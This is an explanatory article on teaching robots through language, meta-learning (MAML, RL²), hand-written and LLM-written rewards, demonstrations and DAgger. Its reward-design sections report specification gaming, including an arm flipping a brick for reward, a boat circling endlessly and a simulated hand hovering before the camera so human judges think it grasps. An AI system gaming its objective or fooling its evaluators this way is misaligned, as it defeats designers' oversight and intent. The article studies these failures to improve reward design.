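# Guiding robot policies with natural language through meta-learning

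## How people tell a robot what to do, and what meta-learning adds

Natural-language guidance of robots is a branch of robot learning in which a person specifies a task in words, giving an instruction before the robot tries and corrections if the attempt goes wrong. This takes less work than the usual methods, in which an engineer writes a formula that scores the robot's behaviour or someone who can already do the task records examples of it. The robot first needs training that connects words to behaviour, and meta-learning is one way to provide it. A model practises learning many tasks, each from very little information, so that a person can later teach it another one with little effort.

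### One task, four specifications

Suppose a person wants a robot to push a red block to a particular spot near a green one. Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) simulated this kind of task in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, and their simulation illustrates the standard terms. A *state* describes the world at one moment. In the simulation it is 19 numbers, including the coordinates of the gripper and the blocks. An *action* is what the robot does next, which here is to push the gripper in one of four directions. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and each simulated attempt lasts 350 steps. A *policy*, π(a | s), is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A physical robot rarely has the full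 state. It has camera images and joint readings, and an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*.

The traditional specification is a *reward function*, a formula that scores states or actions. For block pushing, Co-Reyes and colleagues used this one at every step:

reward = −(distance from gripper to block + 5 × distance from block to target)

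If the gripper is 2 units from the block and the block is 3 units from the target, the reward is −17. If the block moves one unit closer to the target and the gripper follows, the reward rises to −12. The first term rewards moving the gripper toward the block, and the second, with five times the weight, rewards moving the block toward the target. Someone had to choose that weight, and both distances have to be measured continuously. In a simulator, the distances are readily available. On a physical robot, measuring them may require the same perception system that the learning was supposed to produce. A robot can also raise its score in ways that the formula's writer never intended.

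Reinforcement learning turns a reward function into a policy by trial and error. The policy makes some attempts, an algorithm adds up the reward along each trajectory, and it then adjusts θ so that actions that led to high totals become more probable. Repeated many times, this maximises the expected return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E averages over the trajectories that the policy produces and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also estimate the value of a state, meaning the return to expect from there onwards. The simplest estimate, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe it, is the average return over all the attempts that passed through that state. Nobody shows the robot which push was right. It gets only the score, which is why the number of attempts can be enormous: Duan, Schulman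 and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, noted that the best Atari-playing systems of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play per game, against two hours for a human player.

A *demonstration* avoids the formula. The person steers the gripper to push the red block to the right spot, and a computer records the states and actions. Imitation learning turns such recordings into a policy. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning with the recorded states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions a* as the correct answers. Training lowers −Σ log π(a* | s), which is small when the policy gives the demonstrator's actions a high probability. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes this from reinforcement learning by the expert's role, which is to show the behaviour instead of grading it. *LeRobot* (2026),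 a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, adds that copying an expert is less risky than letting a real machine explore. But the demonstrator has to be able to do the task, and a cloned policy can drift as small errors carry it into states that the recordings never covered. A single recording is also ambiguous. If the green block is somewhere else the next day, the recording doesn't show whether the red block should go to the same coordinates or to the same side of the green block.

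A person can give an *instruction* in seconds, such as "Move red block close to green block" from the Berkeley simulation, with no formula and no skill at pushing. But an instruction is neither a score nor an example, so neither of the two learning methods can use it directly. The policy has to take the sentence L as an extra input, π(a | s, L), and must already have learned how sentences of that kind relate to pushes. The sentence may still be ambiguous, because many spots are close to the green block and the person has one of them in mind. Co-Reyes and colleagues made their instruction ambiguous on purpose by naming one of the two obstacles nearest the target and omitting the target's position.

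The fourth way keeps the instruction and adds *corrections*. If the robot pushed the wrong block, the person says "Touch the red block"; if it stopped slightly to the right of the spot, the person says "Move a little left". Co-Reyes and colleagues show one such exchange in their slides, in which a cyan block had to go below a magenta one. The robot solved the task after being told to touch the cyan block, move closer to the magenta block, move a lot up, and move a little up. Each correction c depends on the attempted trajectory τ, written c ~ F(τ). The policy's design has to account for this dependence, because "a little left" means nothing without the trajectory it refers to. Co-Reyes and colleagues also argue that a person should need to intervene less often with corrections, because a sentence carries many bits of information and a bare approval or preference carries about one. That is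 plausible, but a policy can use the extra information only if it has learned what the words mean.

### Two ways of learning to learn

Ordinary machine learning trains a model for one task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a network that distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The network's test results don't measure how well it would distinguish cats from horses, although much of the skill involved (finding the animal, comparing ears and noses) would carry over. Meta-learning tries to learn this transferable skill by using whole tasks as training examples.

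Meta-learning starts from a task distribution p(T). For block pushing, each task is a choice of block, target and layout, while the gripper and its four actions stay the same. Meta-training draws a task, and an inner loop learns it from a small amount of data. The result is tested on fresh data from the same task, and an outer loop changes the model to improve its performance after learning. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes the test error on the sampled tasks as the training error of the outer loop. Meta-testing then uses tasks that the researchers held back. Methods differ mainly in where the inner loop stores what it learns.

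Finn and colleagues store it in the weights. Their method, MAML, looks for a starting point θ from which one or a few steps of gradient descent suffice for any task in the distribution. Write Lᵢ(θ) for the loss on task i, a number that is low when the model does well. The inner update is

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ),

where ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. The outer objective judges the starting point by the loss after that step:

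minimise over θ:  Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)).

The outer loop minimizes this sum by gradient descent with its own step size β. This requires differentiating through the inner gradient step, which involves second derivatives, though one variant drops them to reduce computation. A single policy trained on all the block tasks at once, with no information about the target, would do best by pushing towards some compromise location. MAML instead evaluates each task's loss at θᵢ′, the parameters after the inner step, so its starting point may perform badly on every task as long as one step on a task leads to good performance there.

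For reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the expected reward, Lᵢ(θ) = −E[Σₜ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]. The robot attempts the new push K times, the reward function for that push scores the attempts, and a gradient step updates the weights. A person with a new task therefore still has to supply a reward function. The method also assumes that good weights for the different tasks lie close together, which Hoppmann and Scholz consider a strong assumption for large networks. They also report that the early layers of a MAML-trained network hardly change during adaptation, which suggests that the benefit comes more from generally useful features than from weights that are especially easy to adapt.

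In RL², Duan and colleagues keep the weights fixed during the inner loop and store what the model learns in the activations of a recurrent network, which has an internal state that persists from step to step. At each step the network takes in the new state, the last action, the reward it earned and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. The internal state carries over between attempts at the same task and resets only when the task changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly trains the weights to maximise the reward summed over *all* the attempts at a task, which makes exploration worthwhile. In a maze with a hidden target, the best strategy is to search efficiently on the first attempt and walk straight to the target on the second. The network can learn this strategy without anyone programming it.

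On slot-machine problems, where a player must discover which of several arms pays best, the procedure RL² learned came close to hand-designed ones. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² collected 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method with optimality guarantees. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind, 438.9 to 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins player and it caught up, so the network had enough capacity and the slow outer training was the weak point. On simulated locomotion, a harder problem, Hoppmann and Scholz describe RL² as improving a little and then levelling off. Neither MAML nor the memory-based methods, which include RL², do best on every task. Hoppmann and Scholz report an average reward near −150 for MAML and near −25 for memory-based methods on one simulated running task, but MAML succeeded almost every time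 on a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

Large language models are a version of the second family whose training data nobody set up as a collection of tasks. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to predict the next piece of text. They then gave it new tasks only through text in its input, as an instruction, some worked examples, or both. They called this adaptation *in-context learning* and identified it with the inner loop of meta-learning. The outer loop is the long training on text, in which many small tasks happen to recur. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from its input or recognises one that it met in training.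 This matters for a robot because, if it only recognises behaviours from training, a correction will work only when the wanted behaviour is among them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, use the term "in-context learning" for any case in which instructions, demonstrations, corrections or earlier experience redirect a robot while its weights stay fixed. They separate evidence about the task from evidence about the world. A correction can specify a new order for assembling parts, while the feel of a tight fit gives information about the parts. Plain reaction is different from in-context learning. A policy that pushes again after seeing a block slip may be following a rule it had from the start, with its action changing because its observation has changed.

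### Who supplies what, and when

MAML and RL² shorten the learning of a new task, but both still need a reward for that task. In 2018, Co-Reyes and colleagues proposed using language instead. Like RL², their policy takes its own past attempts as input and adapts with fixed weights, but it receives sentences rather than rewards. After the policy is meta-trained on other tasks, a person can teach it a new one by writing an instruction, then watching each attempt and adding a correction.

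Meta-training still used rewards. For each meta-training task, Co-Reyes and colleagues wrote a reward function and used reinforcement learning to train a near-optimal policy, which supplied the correct actions for the language-guided model to copy. They also needed an instruction for every task and a source of corrections for every failed attempt. A claim that a robot learns "without rewards" or "without demonstrations" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which phase it refers to.

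| Method | Supplied during meta-training | Supplied for the new task |
|---|---|---|
| MAML for reinforcement learning, Finn and colleagues | A reward function for every training task | Several attempts, scored by the new task's reward function |
| RL², Duan and colleagues | A reward function for every training task | Rewards from the new task, received as the policy acts |
| In-context learning in GPT-3, Brown and colleagues | A large body of text | An instruction, worked examples, or both |
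| Language corrections, Co-Reyes and colleagues | Reward functions, near-optimal policies, instructions and corrections | An instruction, then a correction after each failed attempt |

The first column lists supervision that developers provide once, and the second lists supervision that users provide for every task. Shifting work from users to developers makes sense if people will want many new tasks and those tasks resemble the training ones. Co-Reyes and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Moving the red block to a different target fits this assumption, but stacking it on the green block would not, however clearly the user asked. Training supervision can also come from human demonstrations instead of rewards. *LeRobot* describes a growing use of behaviour cloning to build general-purpose robot models, which depends on the less visible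 work of collecting those demonstrations. The second column needs the same scrutiny, because in the 2018 experiments a computer program generated the corrections in place of a user, even for the new tasks.

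## What goes wrong with hand-written reward functions

A reward function can fail in three ways. The robot may be unable to compute it, the learning algorithm may never find the behaviour that earns reward, or the behaviour that earns the most reward may differ from the one the designer wanted. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into all three problems while training a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm and gripper had nine joints in total, and each attempt lasted 150 actions, or 7.5 seconds.

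### Measurement

The obvious reward for this task is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise, but checking whether they are stacked requires knowing their positions. As with the block-pushing formula, the simulator supplies these. Popov and colleagues used them in the reward and also passed them to the policy. They point out that a real arm would need extra instruments to locate the bricks. If a camera-based perception system locates them, the robot gets the wrong reward whenever that system gets a brick's position wrong.

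Another option is to learn the reward from images. In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) trained a network to score how well a video of a simulated robot, filmed from three viewpoints, matches a sentence such as "push the green button". The score, which doesn't use object coordinates, served as extra reward while a policy learned a task. But to produce example videos for the network, they trained a separate policy for each of 1,300 scenes using the benchmark's hand-written rewards. They say human demonstrations would also have worked. Either way, someone has to specify the tasks before the reward can be learned, and their experiments still relied on the simulator to detect whether the robot had finished.

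### Sparse rewards and shaping

A reward given only on success is called *sparse*. If every attempt scores zero, the algorithm has no high-scoring actions to make more probable. A randomly moving arm will occasionally lift a brick but will almost never stack it on another, and Popov and colleagues found that their arm made no progress on the full task with the sparse reward alone. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports much the same for a set of difficult manipulation tasks, with one exception. Goyal and colleagues compared sparse rewards with *dense* ones, which give some signal at every step, in 39 simulated scenes. The dense rewards produced significantly more successes in 16 of them. In the other 23, the task was presumably either easy enough to learn with the sparse reward or too hard to learn with either reward within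 500,000 steps.

Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. Popov and colleagues gave a reward of 0.125 when the fingers were close to the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. With only the lifting reward added to the stacking reward, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reward for closeness sped this up, but the arm still never got beyond grasping. It learned to stack only after they added terms that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached the other one.

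Every term added to a reward function gives the policy something else to maximise. In one version the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game in which the designers added points for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy under that reward was to circle forever, hitting the same blocks, without finishing the race.

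There is a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a potential φ(s), a number for how promising the state is, and pays only for changes in it:

F(sₜ) = γ φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₋₁).

With γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to φ(last state) − φ(first state), because the intermediate terms cancel. A boat that returns to its starting state therefore gets no net bonus for the lap. Goyal and colleagues, who used this form, cite proofs that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee covers only harm caused by shaping, so it doesn't help if the underlying reward is wrong, and someone still has to think of a potential that speeds up learning. Many practical rewards don't have this form, including the block-pushing formula behind the Berkeley experts, which penalizes distance at every step.

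Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping, by starting attempts at random points along successful trajectories. The arm sometimes began with the brick nearly in place, so the sparse reward was enough for it to learn the task within a million steps. The trajectories came from a controller that could already stack. On a real robot, a human demonstrator could supply them, so this method replaces reward design with the work of collecting demonstrations.

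### The flipped brick

The best-known failure in this experiment concerned the lifting bonus. Popov and colleagues reasoned that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper. This is only true if the height refers to a sensible point on the brick, and in one version they had used what they call "the wrong reference point". The arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues give the details: the reward was the height of the underside of the red brick, paid while the arm wasn't touching it. As a formula,

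r = z(underside of red brick) if the gripper is not touching the brick, and 0 otherwise.

Let h be the height of a brick, ignoring the studs. The resting positions then score as follows:

- upright on the table: r = 0
- stacked on the blue brick: r = h
- upside down on the table: r = h

The underside of a flipped brick faces the ceiling, exactly as far above the table as the underside of a stacked one, so the formula can't tell the two apart. Flipping takes a nudge, while stacking takes a grasp, a lift and an accurate placement. The flip also pays sooner. If the reward accrues at every step, a brick flipped at step 20 of 150 collects about 130h, and a brick stacked at step 60 collects about 90h. (An upside-down brick on top of the blue one would score 2h per step, but getting it there is at least as hard as stacking, and a learner that improves by trial and error will hit on the flip long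 before.)

The fix is to require that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are obvious once someone has watched the flip, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily miss one. They also argue that careful specification matters more as learning algorithms improve, since a weak algorithm might never have found the loophole. This seems right to me for flaws of this kind, because nothing was wrong with the learning here and a better learner would have flipped the brick sooner.

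### How often experts get it wrong

Reward design is mostly trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function that way. The researchers then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design rewards for a deliberately simple problem. An agent has 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

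The participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of them shaped their rewards. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submission and checked whether it did as well at the real goal as the best policy under the plain reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submissions passed. With the two in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the experts wrote a reward that failed to specify the task.

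One participant ranked the agent's possible states from best to worst, giving 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. A hungry agent that stays at the water and drinks earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over 200 steps, without risk. If it walks nine steps to the food, it has only a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of arriving without becoming thirsty, and a hungry, thirsty agent loses 1 at every step back to the water. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked states in this way, while only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

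They also found that a reward can suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real goal. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a nearly unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. These results all come from one toy problem, but it had only four numbers to set and a known correct answer. Most robot tasks have more numbers to set and no known correct answer.

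In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used shaping, such as bonuses for staying in the middle of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Nine of the papers had enough detail to calculate the total reward for particular trips. In seven of those nine, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination would receive a higher total reward than one that stays parked.

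A harder test asks what crash rate a reward function treats as acceptable. Write G for the total reward of a trip, and find the probability p of success at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 if it succeeds and −400 if it ends in a crash halfway, and parking earns 0. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when 80% of trips succeed, which means four successful trips for each crash. The car covers 4 × 10 + 5 = 45 km per crash at that rate, so any car that crashes less often earns more by driving than by parking. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with American accident figures. Even under the strictest reward, a car would earn more by driving than by parking if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a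 drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One practical argument for lenient penalties is that a beginner facing a heavy one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. This keeps the definition of the task separate from the aids to learning it, which none of the eight shaped rewards they examined closely did.

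### Letting a language model write the reward

If people are bad at choosing the terms and weights, perhaps a language model can do it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a sentence describing a task and the source code of the simulator, with any existing reward removed. The system then ran this loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions as Python code.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate in the simulator.
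3. A *fitness function* F, which the benchmark's designers had written, scores each trained policy on the actual task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, its score and a record of how each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Each search consists of five rounds and 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. In their example of a hand rotating an object, the revisions sharpened the rotation term, rewrote the term for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. A person tuning a reward makes the same kinds of change. Removing the record of individual terms lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6%.

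Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83%. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, though after Booth's study expert rewards seem a weaker standard. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are poor at combining them. Consistent with this, starting the search from a human reward beat both the human reward and the ordinary search on the tasks they tried. Eureka's rewards still depend on a particular algorithm, because the method selects candidates under one training set-up.

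Eureka's more basic limit is that a person has to define success in advance, through F. For 20 of the 29 tasks, F was a yes-or-no test of success, a sparse reward that is hard to learn from. Eureka turned that test into a learnable reward, but it did not choose the test. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The humanoid ended up slower, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred its gait.

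Later systems have tried to remove F, the measure of success. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had language models derive it from a written description of the system and the goal. They report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, without using the simulator's source code. However, the average candidate reward fails, so the method needs several complete runs to find a good one. If the model misreads the description, its reward and its test of success can be wrong in the same way.

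Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, show that testing only for success can miss how a robot completes a task. They asked for a humanoid that walks up to a package, stands behind it and pushes it gently to a target. Eureka, running on GPT-5, produced a policy that threw the package there. This counted as success, and the numbers Eureka feeds back don't record the throwing. Their own system splits the instruction into steps, and a model that can interpret video scores each trained policy on every step and describes what went wrong before the next revision. On four humanoid tasks, its policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. Both systems did well on 12 simpler tabletop tasks. However, GPT-4.1 rated how well the policies followed instructions, so one model was judging work that another model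 had selected. Human judges can also be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) used GPT-6 Astra for 19 tasks on four robots, including walking, waving and a handstand. The model first writes a reference motion, which is a path for the body and limbs, and training rewards the policy for following it. If the trained policy fails, the model can revise the motion as well as the reward. The results got an average rating of 3.97 from 57 people. A version with no revisions after the first training run got 3.60, and a Eureka-style search that revised only the reward got 2.10. So even with a 2026 model, reward code alone did badly at conveying what a movement should look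 like, and an example of the movement helped a great deal, even when the model had made it up. Li and colleagues trained all the policies in simulation, then ran two of them, walking and waving, on a real robot.

Other recent work improves the search for reward functions but keeps the rest of the method. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises candidate reward functions as a tree and tests them in the same simulators as Eureka. *MLREF* (2026) compares itself with both and gives each 80 training runs. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that in methods of this kind, thousands of weight updates follow each call to the language model. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes language in these methods as a bridge to control through reinforcement learning. If someone teaching a robot says "push it, don't throw it", the remark therefore takes effect only after another round of training.

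Language models now do most of the work of making a reward learnable. They write shaping terms at least as well as most experts, given enough compute for the training runs. Measurement now depends on the simulator. Eureka's code can use a fingertip's position because the simulator supplies it, and the finished policy needs no reward on the robot, but someone still has to build a simulation that contains the right objects and behaves enough like the real ones. Designers also still have to specify what they want, now through a success test, a written description or a video model's evaluation, and each of these can misstate their intention, as the height of a brick's underside did. The most dependable check in these studies is still a person watching the robot, and a person who can recognise the right behaviour may find demonstrating it easier than scoring it.

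## What demonstrations cost and where they fail

A demonstration removes the need for a formula, but someone has to perform the task with the robot's body. A person who can pick up a coffee cup without thinking may struggle to do it through an arm with a two-fingered gripper, different joints and no sense of touch. Behaviour cloning needs actions that the robot can repeat, and there are several ways to get them.

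### Performing a task with the robot's body

The most direct way to demonstrate a task is to hold the robot and move it. *KineDex*, a system covered in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), transfers a person's finger movements directly to a robot hand and records touch signals. On two tasks, it collected data more than twice as fast as remote control did.

Remote control, or *teleoperation*, is more common. A person moves a set of controls, the robot follows, and a computer records the robot's joint positions and camera images. In a leader-follower system, the controls are an arm whose joint angles the robot copies, so every recorded movement is one the robot can make. *U-ARM* (2025) lists ALOHA, a two-armed system of this kind, at $24,000. Teleoperation is also slow. *RoboPaint* (2026) found that it took 2.57 times as long as working by hand for simple pick-and-place,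 and up to 5.33 times as long for tasks that need two coordinated hands, such as folding clothes. Operators also don't touch the objects, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* warns that their demonstrations therefore don't capture how people use contact.

Filming people at work requires no robot. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and yielded 14 minutes of demonstration (38 episodes) per person-hour, while one person filming their own hands produced 45 minutes (214 episodes). But video contains no robot actions, so software has to estimate how the hand moved and translate this into movements of a differently shaped robot. Any error in the estimate becomes a wrong action in the training data. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that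 images can't fully determine the forces and contacts involved. *HumanScale* (2026) still argues that such video can be better than robot data for pretraining, the broad training that precedes adaptation to a particular robot.

A handheld gripper is a compromise in which the person feels the object through the tool, and the recorded movements are those of a gripper rather than a hand. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports over 100,000 hours of data collected this way, compared with about 7,200 hours on the developers' own robots, and describes teleoperation as "slow, costly, and hardware-bound".

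### Hours and prices

Demonstrating one narrow task is fairly quick. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) puts a teleoperated demonstration at about 48 seconds, including the time to reset the scene, so 150 of them take two hours. Training one policy to do many things requires far more data. Developers of *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, now train on thousands of hours of recordings. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) compiles figures for several of them. The largest totals are for Generalist AI, reported in the company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and in The Robot Report's coverage of its next model.

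| Model | Hours of training data | Kind of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | about 10,000 | Teleoperated robots | Kadam and Parsa |
| LingBot-VLA | about 20,000 | Robot data | Kadam and Parsa |
| π*0.6 | "tens of thousands" | Robot data | Kadam and Parsa |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20,000 | Human video | Kadam and Parsa |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000, then about 10,000 | Handheld grippers, then mostly robots | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
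| GEN-0 | 270,000 | "Real-world manipulation trajectories" | Generalist AI |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | "Real-world data" | The Robot Report |

These totals aren't directly comparable. Generalist AI's descriptions don't include how many of its hours involved a robot, and the biggest total with a clear breakdown, Xiaomi's, comes mostly from handheld grippers. Outsiders have much less data. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

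*PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates that the labour for one usable hour of teleoperated data in North America costs about $290, or $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions. At $290 an hour, the labour for a dataset the size of π0's would cost $2.9 million. In China, the PyRUA-DataFarm developers obtained a quote of about $117 per hour for the full service. They had a reason to make teleoperation look expensive, because they were promoting a cheaper alternative that generates data in simulation, but commercial prices can exceed their estimates. *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley teaching humanoids* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Encord, a San Francisco company, charges up to $1,000 per hour of data. One of its operators can spend a whole working day using a pair of robot arms to pour the same cup of coffee.

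Much of the time spent collecting demonstrations produces no usable recording. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a centre in Wuhan where 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts operate 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours a day. That is about 5.6 hours of trainer time per usable hour, not counting the employees who label the footage.

### How small errors grow

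Developers usually test a cloned policy on recordings held back from training. Those recordings contain the demonstrator's states, but on the robot the policy faces the states that its own actions lead to. Let ε be its average probability of a wrong action in the demonstrator's states, and T the number of steps in an attempt. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the policy would average εT mistakes per attempt, which is one mistake for ε = 0.01 and T = 100. But a mistake changes the states that follow. If the gripper drifts two centimetres sideways, the block appears at an angle that none of the recordings show, and the 1% error rate no longer applies.

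Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound for this problem. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, J is the expected total cost of an attempt (so lower is better here), and π* is the expert:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra term is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This equals the maximum total cost of a 100-step attempt, so the bound guarantees nothing.

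The bound is loose for many tasks, but a policy really can do this badly, because ε is only an average. Suppose a policy takes the wrong action at the first step of every attempt and the right one in the demonstrator's other 99 states. Its average error on the recordings is 1%. If there is no way back after the first step, it fails at all 100. Spreading the same error rate evenly over the steps gives a less extreme result, which depends on what happens after a mistake:

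| After a mistake | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The policy is back on course at the next step | 1 |
| Every step is wrong until another mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| The policy never recovers | 37 |
| The policy never recovers, and always errs at the first step | 100 |

The figure of 29 follows from a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite, and the 37 is a direct calculation. Without recovery, a 50-step attempt loses about 11 steps and a 100-step attempt loses 37, so doubling the length more than triples the loss.

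More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a video game by copying a human player. The track floats in space, and extra laps from the player didn't reduce the number of times the kart fell off, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a policy trained to copy an expert kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle.

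Newer robot policies reduce compounding error by predicting a block of future actions at once, which Kadam and Parsa call *action chunking*. A policy that commits to 50 actions at a time makes two decisions in 100 steps, so it has fewer chances to react to its own drift. But each decision is harder, and the robot responds later if something moves. Action chunking also doesn't give the policy any examples of recovery.

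### DAgger and its price

Ross and colleagues' solution was to collect the missing examples. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy controls the robot for some attempts, and a computer records the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. For each of those states, the expert gives the action that they would have taken.
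4. The new pairs of states and expert actions join all the earlier ones, and supervised learning trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can also control some of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with hopeless situations. The 2018 Berkeley method adapted this loop to policies that take corrections as input.

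Under its assumptions, DAgger finds a policy with

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u T ε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve over the states visited during training. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action adds cost only on the step where it happens, u = 1, and with an error of 0.01 over 100 steps the main term is 1 instead of 100. If the expert may lose five steps getting back on course, the main term is 5. If nobody can recover, as when the robot knocks a glass off the table, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex loss, a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point. A deep network's loss generally isn't strongly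 convex, so the result is a good reason to try the method on modern robot policies but doesn't guarantee how well it will work.

The method worked well in the kart game. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the policy never fell off the track. But each lap added about 1,000 states, so an expert had to supply about 15,000 steering commands for one track. The *Super Mario* experiment used 100,000 states over 20 rounds, and its expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A person can't label that many states for every new household task. The robot also has to make mistakes before anyone can label them, which is much less acceptable on a road than in a kart game.

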